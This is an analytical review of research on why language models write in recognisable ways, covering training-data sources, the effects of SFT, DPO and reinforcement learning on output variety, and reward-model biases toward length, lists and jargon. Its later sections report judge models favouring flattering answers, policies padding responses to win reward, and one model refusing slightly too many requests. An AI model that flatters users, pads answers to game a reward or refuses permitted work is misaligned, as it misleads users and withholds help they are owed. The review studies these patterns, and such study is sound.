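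A version of frequency matching might still be right. Prediction depends on the prompt, and many of the post-training stories are fan fiction about existing characters, where the name Elias is unlikely to appear. Its share could be much higher among answers to a bare request for a story. Consistent with this, Hamilton and Mimno found that stories with the 11 words were concentrated in topics of generic fiction, and in one dataset of prompts with several constraints the share was 20.4%. But they don't report the share for bare requests, and it would have to be very high to account for 88%.

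The training stage at which the model sees a story could also matter. The words appear in 3.0% of the stories in the SFT data, 8.0% of the preferred stories in the DPO data and 10.9% of the stories in the reinforcement learning data. SFT trains a model to match the frequencies in its data, but DPO and reinforcement learning don't, so a few hundred preferred stories could have an influence out of proportion to their number.

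Hamilton and Mimno conjecture that alignment training steers the model away from adult content, crude humour and copyrighted characters, and that quiet tales about lighthouse keepers may be the safest examples left. They leave this question to future work. Several topics in the post-training stories often include adult content or crude humour, but OLMo 3 doesn't usually produce either. The conjecture would help explain why models from four developers write such similar stories, since all four presumably discourage the same things. It doesn't explain why the stories are about lighthouses rather than farms or railway stations, which are just as harmless.

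Mozo Quesada and colleagues describe Hamilton and Mimno's study as an end-to-end attribution of the pattern to its source documents. That seems too strong. Hamilton and Mimno found documents containing the words, but they didn't retrain OLMo 3 without the 3,053 stories to see whether Elias disappeared. They also couldn't search the data behind Claude, Gemini or GPT.

### Do em dashes come from markdown?

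*The Last Fingerprint* traces models' use of em dashes to markdown in their training text. Much of the web text that models train on comes from sites that use markdown, such as GitHub and Stack Overflow. In markdown, a hyphen can introduce a list item and a row of hyphens can divide sections, so dashes mark the boundaries between units. On this account, models learn to mark boundaries with dashes, and post-training then strengthens or weakens the habit. In plain prose, the em dash is the only boundary-marking dash that still counts as normal punctuation. The paper acknowledges that the em dash isn't part of markdown's syntax, so its claim is that the habit carries over from hyphens to em dashes.

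The most direct test is the small comparison of the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The tuned model used fewer markdown features than the base model. It also used no em dashes in 9,241 words, while the base model used 4 in 8,186 words (0.49 per 1,000). The paper takes those four dashes as evidence that a latent tendency to use them exists before post-training.

Four dashes are too few to estimate the rate precisely. Even if they occurred independently of each other, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.3 per 1,000 words. The observed rate is close to the one Mahapatra found in the Pile, and far below the average for the paper's sample of published essays. A base model that simply matched its corpus would produce about this many dashes without any special tendency to use them. Because Meta's tuning removed the dashes, this pair of models isn't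 evidence that post-training amplifies them.

The other evidence comes from twelve tuned models. Those that used more markdown in their essays also tended to use more em dashes (a correlation of about 0.57), which gives the account some support. There are exceptions, such as Claude Opus 4.6, which used many dashes and little markdown. Several of the models also share a developer, so they aren't twelve independent cases.

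When the prompt ruled out markdown without mentioning dashes, GPT-4.1 kept most of its em dashes, which the paper attributes to their being ordinary punctuation. Claude Opus 4.6 used 98% fewer em dashes under the same instruction, and the paper attributes the difference to post-training. The paper concedes that an explanation that fits both results is hard to test. It proposes searching training corpora for dashes at structural boundaries, or testing a model trained on text with very little markdown, but does neither.

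The main rival explanation for frequent em dashes is edited prose. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* suggests that the habit may come from training on heavily edited professional writing, from rewards for setting ideas off clearly, or from both. Ocal thinks developers give more weight to respected authors and journalists, who use the dash often, though he offers no data. Goedecke more specifically suggests scanned print books. He reports that GPT-3.5 didn't use em dashes, while GPT-4o used about ten times as many as its predecessor. Court filings show that Anthropic began scanning print books in February 2024, and he assumes that OpenAI did something similar. If the new books were mostly from the late 1800s and early 1900s, they would have contained more dashes than modern prose.

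The timing fits, but the numbers don't fit very well. In the study Goedecke cites, dashes peaked in 1860 at about 0.35% of words, and the modern rate is 0.25 to 0.275%. Even a model trained entirely on prose from 1860 would therefore produce about 3.5 dashes per 1,000 words if it matched its training text, a third of GPT-4.1's rate. Goedecke also wonders why models don't sound more like *Moby-Dick* if they learned their punctuation from old books, and he calls the theory largely speculation.

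Neither explanation accounts for the observed rates without post-training. According to 99% Invisible's *The Em Dash*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, claimed that his team added more em dashes because users liked them. Edited prose seems the simpler source for the dash itself, because it contains the same character used in the same way. But nobody has measured how much either kind of text contributed.

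There is even less evidence linking two other well-known habits to the training text. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), a paper on the "not X but Y" construction, suggests that models learned it from advertising copy and motivational posts, but describes this as a plausible explanation that has not been measured. It also cites Juzek and Ward, who studied words such as "delve" and found no evidence that the raw training data caused their overuse.

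### When the training text comes from models

All of this assumes that the training text shows how people write, which is less and less true of the web. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran detection software on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers train on. After correcting for the software's known errors, they estimate that the share of pages with text that a model wrote or edited rose from near zero before 2022 to about 24% in August 2026. Since January 2025, that share has grown by about 8 percentage points a year.

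Say a model-written page uses some construction ten times as often as a human-written one. If 24% of equally long pages come from models, the average rate in the corpus is

$$0.76 \times 1 + 0.24 \times 10 = 3.16$$

times the human rate. A new base model that matched this corpus perfectly would overuse the construction threefold before any post-training. A researcher who searched the corpus would find the construction there in abundance and might conclude that the model had learned it from people. And if the same researcher used the corpus as the human baseline, the feature ratio would be 1, and the overuse would disappear from the results.

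The real effect is probably smaller for most developers, because the estimate includes pages that a model only edited and developers filter web text before training. Model-written text is also rarer on well-connected sites, at 11.6% of pages in the most central group and 27.5% in the least central. Visokay and colleagues conclude that earlier models increasingly shape the style of newer ones, but they measured web pages, not the models trained on them.

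Evidence from older models is suggestive but mixed. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* included davinci-002, an old base model from OpenAI, and found its style close to human writing. It did especially well on a dimension where most newer models failed, which measures whether a text refers to things explicitly or relies on the situation ("over there", "yesterday"). The paper says davinci-002 is probably the last of the models it tested that wasn't trained on the output of earlier ones, and compares it to steel made before the first atomic tests, which is free of radioactive contamination.

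But davinci-002 also had no instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, so its human-like style could have either cause. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B helps to separate the two. It is newer and may well have trained on some model-written text, yet it had the best overall score in the benchmark. Its instruction-tuned version, which started from the same pretraining, failed completely on some of the texts. For these models, post-training seems to matter more than contamination. Contamination could matter more in newer models, because Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024. The growth rates that Visokay and colleagues report imply that only about 11% of pages contained model-written text even six months later.

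Names such as "Elias" and "Elara" more likely come from the post-training data. "Elara" hardly occurs in the novels or the pretraining data, but it appears 108 times per million words in OLMo 3's post-training stories. About three quarters of those stories derive from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, and several of the smaller datasets are named after reasoning models such as R1. OLMo therefore probably learned "Elara" from stories written by other models, whose training data is mostly unpublished.

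## At which stage of training do the patterns become strong?

Hamilton and Mimno found names like "Elara" far more often in OLMo 3's post-training stories than in its pretraining fiction. This suggests that some patterns become strong during post-training, but post-training has several stages, and searching the data can't show how each stage changes the model. A more direct method is to compare checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training, from before and after each stage.

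### The claim that post-training is superficial

An influential early answer was the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA*. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment (roughly, post-training) teaches it which style and format to use with people.

If that is right, a few examples should be enough. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMa model on 1,000 prompts and answers, with no preference training. They chose varied prompts but kept the answers uniform in style. They wrote some of the answers themselves, and many of those acknowledged the question before answering it. On 300 test prompts, crowd workers rated the model's answers equal to or better than those of GPT-4 in 43% of cases, and those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%.

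Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, studied how post-training changes a model's predictions. They had a post-trained model answer 1,000 prompts with greedy decoding. At each position, they gave the base model the same prompt and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the token the post-trained model had chosen. On average, that token was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%.

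The remaining 5 to 8% of tokens, depending on the models, were mostly stylistic. They included "Thank", "Hello", "However", "sorry", the start of "Remember", and the "1" that opens a numbered list. The two models' predictions differed most in the first few tokens of an answer and less and less after that.

A small share of tokens can still determine the form of a whole answer. In an answer of 300 tokens, 5 to 8% is 15 to 24 tokens, which is enough to start a greeting, a list, a caveat and a closing summary. Once the "1" that starts a list has been written, the base model continues the list without post-training.

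The method also misses some of the change. The base model is always given the post-trained model's text so far, so it never starts the list itself. The ranking also ignores how large the probabilities are. Suppose both models rank "Sure" as the most likely opening, but the base model gives it a 40% chance and the post-trained model gives it 99%. The method counts no shift, even though the post-trained model's sampled answers would open with "Sure" far more often.

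Lin and colleagues also showed that a base model can produce the assistant's typical layout without post-training. They placed a system prompt and three example answers before the user's question. The examples affirmed the question, listed detailed points and ended with a summary and disclaimers. With this prompt, strong base models matched or beat their post-trained versions in the paper's evaluation. Post-training therefore turned a layout the base model could already produce into the default.

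Researchers have since disputed the word "superficial". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that terms such as "knowledge" and "format" were too vague to test. They instead measure how much information it takes to adapt a model to a task $T$. This is the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches a score of $\delta$ when it can use the model's weights $\theta$:

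$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

Nobody can compute this minimum exactly, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues searched for short programs and treated their lengths as upper bounds. For some tasks, a program of 151 kilobytes (about the size of an image file) gave strong performance. Getting the best performance from a base model typically took megabytes or gigabytes, but post-trained models reached the same level with far shorter programs. The study tested mathematics, translation and following instructions, so it doesn't give a figure for a writing habit. *Represented but misread* (2026) counts more strongly against the hypothesis, because it found that post-training altered the models' early layers and the quality of their judgements, as well as the output format.

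This dispute is mostly about knowledge and ability. Both sides accept that post-training changes the form of answers.

### Human, base and post-trained continuations

Lin and colleagues compared predictions one token at a time, while Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, compared whole passages. They took the openings of human-written scientific abstracts, stories, opinion pieces, college essays and news articles, and had a base model and its post-trained version continue each one. They then compared these continuations with the original human one, keeping only model continuations within 20% of its length.

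They then measured how much of each continuation appears word for word in a large collection of public text from before 2023. For each of the $N$ words in a text, let $\ell_i$ be the length of the longest run of words that starts there and occurs somewhere in the collection $C$. The overlap density is the average:

$$\rho_C(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i$$

For example, if the collection contains the whole phrase "the cat sat down", the runs have lengths 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the density is 2.5. If it contains "the cat" and "sat down" but not "cat sat", the lengths are 2, 1, 2 and 1, and the density is 1.5.

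In all five genres, the human continuations had the highest density, followed by the base models' and then the post-trained models'. The gap was smallest for opinion pieces. The collection may contain the articles the human texts came from, which would give them an advantage. Comparing base models with post-trained models is fairer, though a base model could also score higher by reciting more memorised text.

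AI detectors, which estimate whether a model wrote a text, separated the two kinds of model much more sharply. Pangram flagged 98.5% of the post-trained models' continuations and 9.2% of the base models', while GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%. Fast-DetectGPT was the only detector that didn't fit this pattern, and it also flagged human writing more often than the others did.

The detectors' developers presumably trained them mainly on the output of chat assistants, since that is what most people submit. If so, a low detection rate for base models shows that they don't write like assistants, but not necessarily that they write like people. Anand and colleagues also screened out base continuations that had broken down, so the 9.2% describes a base model's better output. Even so, a gap of 89 points between models with the same pretraining is strong evidence that post-training produces most of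 what Pangram detects. In a further experiment, changing the post-trained models' internal activations as they wrote lowered the detection rates for most of them.

### Three training paths for Olmo 3

Comparing a base model with a finished assistant can't separate the effects of SFT from those of DPO or reinforcement learning. Olmo 3's developers released checkpoints from every training stage, and *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) uses 13 of them, all with 7 billion parameters. The checkpoints come from three training paths that start from the same base model. Think and Instruct both go through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, but on different data. RL-Zero applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

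Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, code, stories and questions about contested values. They removed the Think models' reasoning and compared only the final answers. Their main measure was the average embedding distance between answers to the same prompt. The table gives the average change at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance:

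| Path | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Retained at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

The training method alone doesn't explain why Think lost more variety than Instruct during SFT, because both had the same kind of training on a little over two million examples. But Think's examples came from only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while Instruct's came from several sources, including three generations of GPT. SFT trains a model to match its examples, so more uniform examples should produce more uniform answers.

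Instruct's SFT also started from the Think model after its SFT, rather than from the base model. On average, variety fell by 62% in the first round of SFT and recovered by 24 points in the second, which is hard to explain unless the training data made a difference. The state of the model before each stage probably matters too. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO reduced Think's variety only a little because little was left after SFT.

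The averages combine tasks with very different results. Five of the 15 tasks are open-ended or resemble everyday chatbot use: two sets of instructions, story prompts, questions about values, and real users' requests. Averaging the paper's figures for these five gives a loss at SFT of about 57% for Think and 55% for Instruct, with only another 5% and 8% at DPO. On the other ten, Think lost 65% at SFT, while Instruct lost 29% at SFT and another 31% at DPO. So for ordinary requests, most of the loss occurred at SFT on both paths, and Instruct's broader data hardly reduced it. One possible reason is that the GPT models in Instruct's data answer such requests about as uniformly as Think's two teachers do.

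The study does not fully test whether the data causes the loss of variety, because the two SFT datasets differ in topics and in whether they contain reasoning, as well as in the number of sources, and the DPO data also differs. Nobody trained the base model on Instruct's SFT data alone, or on Think's prompts with answers from more teachers. The evidence supports the wording used in most of the paper, that the location of the loss "co-varies" with the data, rather than the abstract's stronger claim that the data determines the collapse. Both paths also ended at similar levels, 38% and 34%, so different data may change when variety disappears more than how much finally remains.

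### Why does RL-Zero keep so much variety?

RL-Zero shows that reinforcement learning doesn't have to make answers uniform, perhaps partly because it changes the base model relatively little. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compared base models with versions trained by RLVR, using a measure based on the full probabilities and not only the ranking. On competition mathematics, the two sets of probabilities were almost identical at more than 83% of positions under one training recipe and more than 98% under a stricter one. SFT on the same base model changed many more positions.

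The changes from reinforcement learning were largest near the start of an answer, with a smaller rise near the end, where the model formats its result and stops. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) and *The Imitation Game* (2026) also found that reinforcement learning changed models less than SFT did. All three studies mainly used mathematics and other reasoning tasks, so they are weaker evidence about essays or advice.

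RL-Zero also kept much of the base model's unreliability. Its versions solved 50 to 61% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. On the same problems, however, reinforcement learning reduced Instruct's variety by 37% of the base model's level, perhaps because it repeatedly rewarded the most common correct method.

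### How much of the loss is wrong answers disappearing?

A model that stops making mistakes will give more similar answers, since there are many ways to be wrong. Few people would miss that kind of variety. For six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured the distance among all 16 answers and then among the correct ones only. If the distance falls just as much among correct answers, the narrowing is genuine. They give these shares:

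| Task | Loss that remains among correct answers | Loss from removing wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions with checkable constraints (IFEval) | 83% | 17% |
| Mathematics (three sets) | 57–64% | 36–43% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 38% | 62% |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | under 10% | over 90% |

The split is rough, because the paper's average distances for MBPP imply that 62 to 65% of the loss remains among correct answers, rather than 38%. There were also fewer problems where the base model gave two or more correct answers to compare, and those were probably the easier ones. Still, wrong answers seem to account for nearly all of the loss on HumanEval and little of it on IFEval, where the instructions are about things like length and format. The loss can't be split this way for stories or advice, because they have no correct answer.

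Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether Think's habit of reasoning before it answers makes its answers alike. They made the models answer directly by giving them an empty reasoning section, and concluded that variety did not return. Their figures support this for most tasks, but not for summaries. On TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts, the distance rose from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. The summaries also got much worse, so some of that variety was probably error.

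The outputs lose variety in meaning more than in wording. On story prompts, the Think model's embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while a measure of varied word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80. The 16 stories were similar but used different phrases. We can therefore learn little from the Olmo 3 figures about sentence style or layout, which the embeddings may hardly reflect.

### Does all fiction converge on one style?

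Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, measured style more directly, using embeddings trained to ignore subject matter. They compared four checkpoints of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model (base, SFT, DPO and RLVR) by having each one continue stories from *The New Yorker*, writing workshops, and StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish. The stories were cut off at 40, 60, 80 or 90% of their length, and each checkpoint wrote five continuations from each cutoff.

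For the *New Yorker* stories, the results changed as follows:

| Measure | Human | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of topic shifts | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Variation in style across stories (human = 1) | 1 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Distance from human style | 0 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

The first row measures how much the jumps in topic between sentences vary in size. A writer who stays with one subject for a page and then changes it abruptly scores high, while one who moves on a little with every sentence scores low. Human writers scored highest. The model's score fell steadily through DPO and changed very little during RLVR.

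The differences in style between the three sources also nearly disappeared. The largest was 0.61 among the human continuations and 0.01 among the model's continuations after RLVR. The model continued a *New Yorker* story in almost the same style as an amateur one, and that style was closer to the amateur writing. Base and post-trained versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma showed similar changes in emotion and topic, though their styles narrowed less consistently.

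The prompt may have caused part of the change from base to SFT, because the base model received only the story, while the later checkpoints also received an instruction in chat format. The effect of DPO is easier to judge because the prompt stayed the same. Among the five continuations of one opening, variation in style fell to 83% of the base level after SFT and to around 40% after DPO and RLVR. For the smaller Instruct model in the study by Karouzos and colleagues, variety of meaning in stories fell by 49% at SFT and only 9% more at DPO. Perhaps SFT mainly narrows what stories are about, and DPO mainly narrows how the model writes them. This is only a guess, because the studies differ in model size, task and measure.

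Post-training moved two emotional measures past the human level. Conflict appeared in about 20% of sentences in the human continuations, 47% in the base model's and 7.5% after RLVR. Neutral sentences rose from 13% in the base model to 45% after RLVR, compared with 29% for the human writers. Conflict therefore ended closer to the human level, going from 27 points too high to 12.5 points too low, while neutral sentences were 16 points off both before and after. These figures contradict Li and colleagues' claim that post-training left each emotional measure further from the human level than the base model had been, which weakens their argument that post-training doesn't resemble good editing. The growing distance from the *New Yorker* style is better evidence for that argument.

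### What do readers gain?

Post-training seems to improve individual answers considerably. Karouzos and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini compare stories from each checkpoint with stories from the base model. It chose the finished Think and Instruct models' stories about 97% of the time, but it chose stories from RL-Zero, which kept all of the base model's variety on this task, only about half the time. Scores for answers to real users' requests rose from −2.0 for the base model to 4.6 for Think and 6.1 for Instruct, on a scale from −8 to 10.

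But no human readers judged these stories, and a post-trained judge may favour the style it was trained to produce. Li and colleagues also ran no reader study, and they make no claim about quality. People did judge the answers in *LIMA*, but they compared post-trained models only with each other. Readers would probably prefer the post-trained models' stories, because base models often wander or repeat themselves, but the 97% figure does not measure how many readers would.

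The stage that removes the most variety isn't always the one that improves quality most. For stories, the judge already preferred the SFT versions 93 to 97% of the time, which left DPO little room to show an improvement. On Alpaca, a set of general instructions, SFT removed 47% of the base model's variety from Instruct, but the judge preferred the SFT answers only 48.7% of the time, no better than chance. DPO raised that to 73.9% and removed only another 15% of the variety.

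## Why are the answers so long and so heavily formatted?

The preference training that made Olmo 3 Instruct's answers more popular can also reward length and formatting, since both influence judges. If judges slightly prefer long answers, the reward model can develop a stronger preference for them, which the language model can then learn.

### How reward models come to favour length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) followed length through this whole chain in *A Long Way to Go*. They took 7-billion-parameter Llama models that had gone through SFT and trained them further with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, on three preference datasets. In WebGPT, people compared answers to general questions. In Stack, upvotes on Stack Exchange decided which answer to a technical question was better. In RLCD, a model wrote both answers, and the one labeled worse came from a prompt designed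 to produce a worse answer.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs where the preferred answer was longer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

People chose the longer WebGPT answer only slightly more than half the time, but the reward model's scores rose steeply with length. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues examined how the reward models learned. On most training pairs, the two answers' scores stayed close together. When the models did score one answer much higher, rightly or wrongly, it was usually the longer one. Length is probably much easier to learn than accuracy or helpfulness.

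To calculate the last row, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers of similar length and measured how much the reward rose within each group. The 2% for WebGPT is uncertain because few answers from before and after PPO were of similar length. With a KL penalty three times as strong, the lengths overlapped more and the share was 15%, which is still low. On Stack, the answers were already close to the length limit, so PPO had less room to lengthen them.

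Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that depends only on length:

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The reward is highest when the answer $y$ has exactly $L$ tokens, with $L$ set to 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. Simulated annotators (OpenAI models with various prompts) compared the results with the SFT model's answers, and chose the new answers this often:

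| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| PPO with the length formula | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

A reward with no information about quality therefore reproduced nearly all of the measured gain. But this doesn't mean that the judges simply picked the longer answer. On WebGPT, answers from the length formula averaged only 118 tokens, while the longest of eight SFT answers averaged 141 and did worse. The length formula also did much worse on RLCD without the KL penalty, at 51%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty discourages repetitive padding, so the model has to add description instead. No humans judged these answers, so the experiment is better evidence of weaknesses in the reward models and the evaluation than of what readers want.

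The bias can sometimes be avoided. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the Stack data so that longer answers no longer won more often, PPO produced answers of 148 tokens, shorter than before training, and the simulated annotators preferred them to the standard PPO answers 57% of the time. Balancing worked less well on RLCD, where the correlation with length fell only to 0.62, and on WebGPT, where the reward model's accuracy dropped to 52.6%, barely better than guessing.

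### Which of these preferences do people share?

Long answers often contain lists and technical terms too, so a correlation can't show which feature a judge is responding to. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) varied five features one at a time: length, list structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). They had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to have more of one feature, then rewrite it back, so both versions in each pair were rewrites. People judged 100 pairs per feature, with three votes per pair. Four open reward models and three chat models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) also judged pairs of this kind.

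The study measures skew, which is how often a model picks the exaggerated version, and miscalibration, which is how often the model disagrees with the human majority on a pair. Miscalibration averaged 39.4%, compared with about 50% for random choices.

For jargon and vagueness, the reward models did worse than chance, disagreeing with people on more than half the pairs. They came closest to people on structure, with about 15% disagreement. The study reports an 89.5% preference for the version with a list, and people chose lists about as often as the reward models did. Heavy use of lists may therefore come from people's own choices, at least for the short, one-sentence questions in this test. The preference for longer versions was weaker, at 60.1%, and matched people's choices less well.

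The sycophancy results show why both measures are useful. The reward models picked the flattering version about as often as people did, but their choices differed from people's on 40.6% of pairs, so they often picked it in different cases. The chat models picked it about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 pairs of answers from the reward models' training data. Annotators chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one had a list, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one had jargon. The preference for jargon is small, and in ordinary data it might exist only because experts use more technical terms and also give better answers. A reward model trained on such data can learn to reward the jargon itself.

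To repair this, Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs where neither answer had a feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected answer, and trained the reward models to keep preferring the other one. The reward models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The new data always put the feature in the worse answer, so the reward models learned to mark down lists even where people liked them. Scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed. Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't train a language model with the repaired reward models, so we don't know how much its answers would have changed.

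### Bold text, lists and emojis

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, built pairs of answers that were identical except for one piece of formatting. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, the one with emojis 86.8% and the one with a list 75.8%. They also found that users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two models, leaned towards bold text, lists and length, though generally less than GPT-4 did. The users didn't share its preference for emojis. A language model trained on a model judge's choices could therefore learn to use emojis even if its users don't care for them.

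The instructions to the judge seem to affect how strongly it prefers certain formats. These preferences were weaker in UltraFeedback, a dataset where GPT-4 rated helpfulness, truthfulness and other qualities separately instead of giving one overall verdict.

A reward model can learn a format bias from very little data. Zhang and colleagues removed formatted examples from a preference dataset, then added pairs in which the preferred answer had a list and the other was the same answer without it. Adding pairs equal to 0.14% of the dataset's size (about 100 pairs at most) raised the reward model's preference for lists from 51% to 71.5%. For bold text, adding 0.7% raised the preference from 57.5% to 88%. The answers in ordinary pairs differ in many ways at once, so the same number of ordinary pairs would probably have less effect.

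The bias then passed to the language model. DPO increased the use of bold text and lists even when the reward model had seen no formatted examples in its preference data. The increase was larger with online training, where the language model keeps writing new answers and the reward model keeps scoring them. Adding bold text is easier than improving an answer, so online training gives the model many chances to try it and be rewarded for it.

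### Do raters favour words like "nuanced"?

Human feedback might explain some word choices too. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had the base and instruction-tuned versions of a small Llama 3.2 model continue 9,853 medical abstracts from their first halves. The tuned version used the verb "underscore" 124.9 times per million words, compared with 4.3 for the base version. For "nuanced", the rates were 51.4 and 0.6, but 0.6 is only one or two uses in the whole sample, so the ratio is unreliable. The tuned model had also gone through supervised fine-tuning, so this comparison can't show that preference training caused the increase.

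Juzek and Ward therefore tested raters directly. They made 30 pairs of abstracts of similar length, with one version in each pair containing many more of the words the tuned model favoured. They recruited raters from the Global South because AI companies often hire raters there. In 52.4% of the 4,039 ratings, raters chose the version with more of these words.

This was significant in a simple test (p < 0.01), but that test assumes every rating is independent, and each person rated up to 20 pairs. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs, and report a highly significant result (z = 33.2). However, that result comes from testing whether the share differs from zero, and the relevant comparison is with one half. From the same numbers, the share is only about 1.5 standard errors above one half, which could well be chance.

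Their earlier study, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), found a slight lean in the opposite direction, which was also not significant. Raters in that study disliked abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, and in the newer study the versions with "nuanced" won only 46.6% of the time. Some raters may already have associated these words with AI. Juzek and Ward's explanation, that hurried raters treat certain words as a sign of quality, is still plausible, but the direct evidence is weak.

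### How evaluation rewarded the same traits

Popular benchmarks gave developers another reason to accept longer answers. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with reference answers, and the model's score is the share it wins. A model could raise its score by writing more, as *RainbowPO* (2024) explains. A newer version, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), estimates the effect of length and removes it. In simplified form, the chance that the judge prefers model $m$'s answer to prompt $x$ is

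$$P = \sigma(a_m + b\,\Delta + c_x)$$

where $a_m$ is the model's quality, $\Delta$ is the difference in length between the two answers, and $c_x$ depends on the prompt. The length-controlled win rate is what the formula gives when $\Delta$ is zero. Suppose quality contributes 0.2, extra length contributes 0.6 and the prompt contributes nothing. The raw win rate is then 69%, and the corrected one is 55%. According to *RainbowPO*, the correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.93 to 0.98.

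This is only partly reassuring, because Chatbot Arena's voters also tend to prefer long, formatted answers. *Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, which ran the site, applied a similar correction to the site's ranking for both length and markdown, and the ranking changed. The work was partly motivated by the puzzlingly high rank of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* describes the model's distinctive style of lists and line breaks, but also mentions that its rival Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused slightly too many requests, so formatting was probably only part of the reason for GPT-4o-mini's high rank.

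In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, LMArena later extended the correction to emojis and emotional tone. The group, now called Arena, warns that the analysis is observational, so positive answers might also be better ones. Likewise, if thorough answers are both longer and better, the length correction removes some of their real advantage along with the advantage of padding.

### Does the problem persist with newer methods?

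Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trained the non-reasoning version of Qwen3-8B with GRPO and a recent reward model. They also tried a rescaled reward:

$$\hat R = R \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell}$$

Here $R$ is the original reward, $\ell$ is the answer's length, $\bar\ell$ is the average length of the group of answers to the same prompt, and $\alpha$ is 0.33. An answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward, and one twice as long keeps 60%. The results on two sets of chat prompts were:

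| Qwen3-8B | Arena-Hard-Auto score | Tokens | AlpacaEval score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| GRPO with rescaled reward | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

Ordinary GRPO doubled the length of the answers, but the model scored slightly higher without the extra tokens. For the smaller Qwen3-4B, GRPO lowered the AlpacaEval score from 40.1 to 33.9 while the answers grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens. These scores come from model judges, so they don't directly measure what readers would prefer.

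Many earlier methods subtract a penalty for length, so a model can earn reward just by being brief. In tests by Li, Lou and colleagues, this made the answers much worse. The rescaled reward uses multiplication instead, so a worthless answer gains nothing from being short.

### Why reasoning traces get longer

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and this working often gets longer during RLVR too. An automatic check supplies the reward, so bias in a reward model can't be the cause. One likely reason is that extra steps help the model get more problems right. Another is a quirk in how GRPO distributes credit, which *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) suggests partly explains why DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer.

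GRPO compares each response's reward with the others in its group. The result for response $i$, called its advantage, is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma_r}$$

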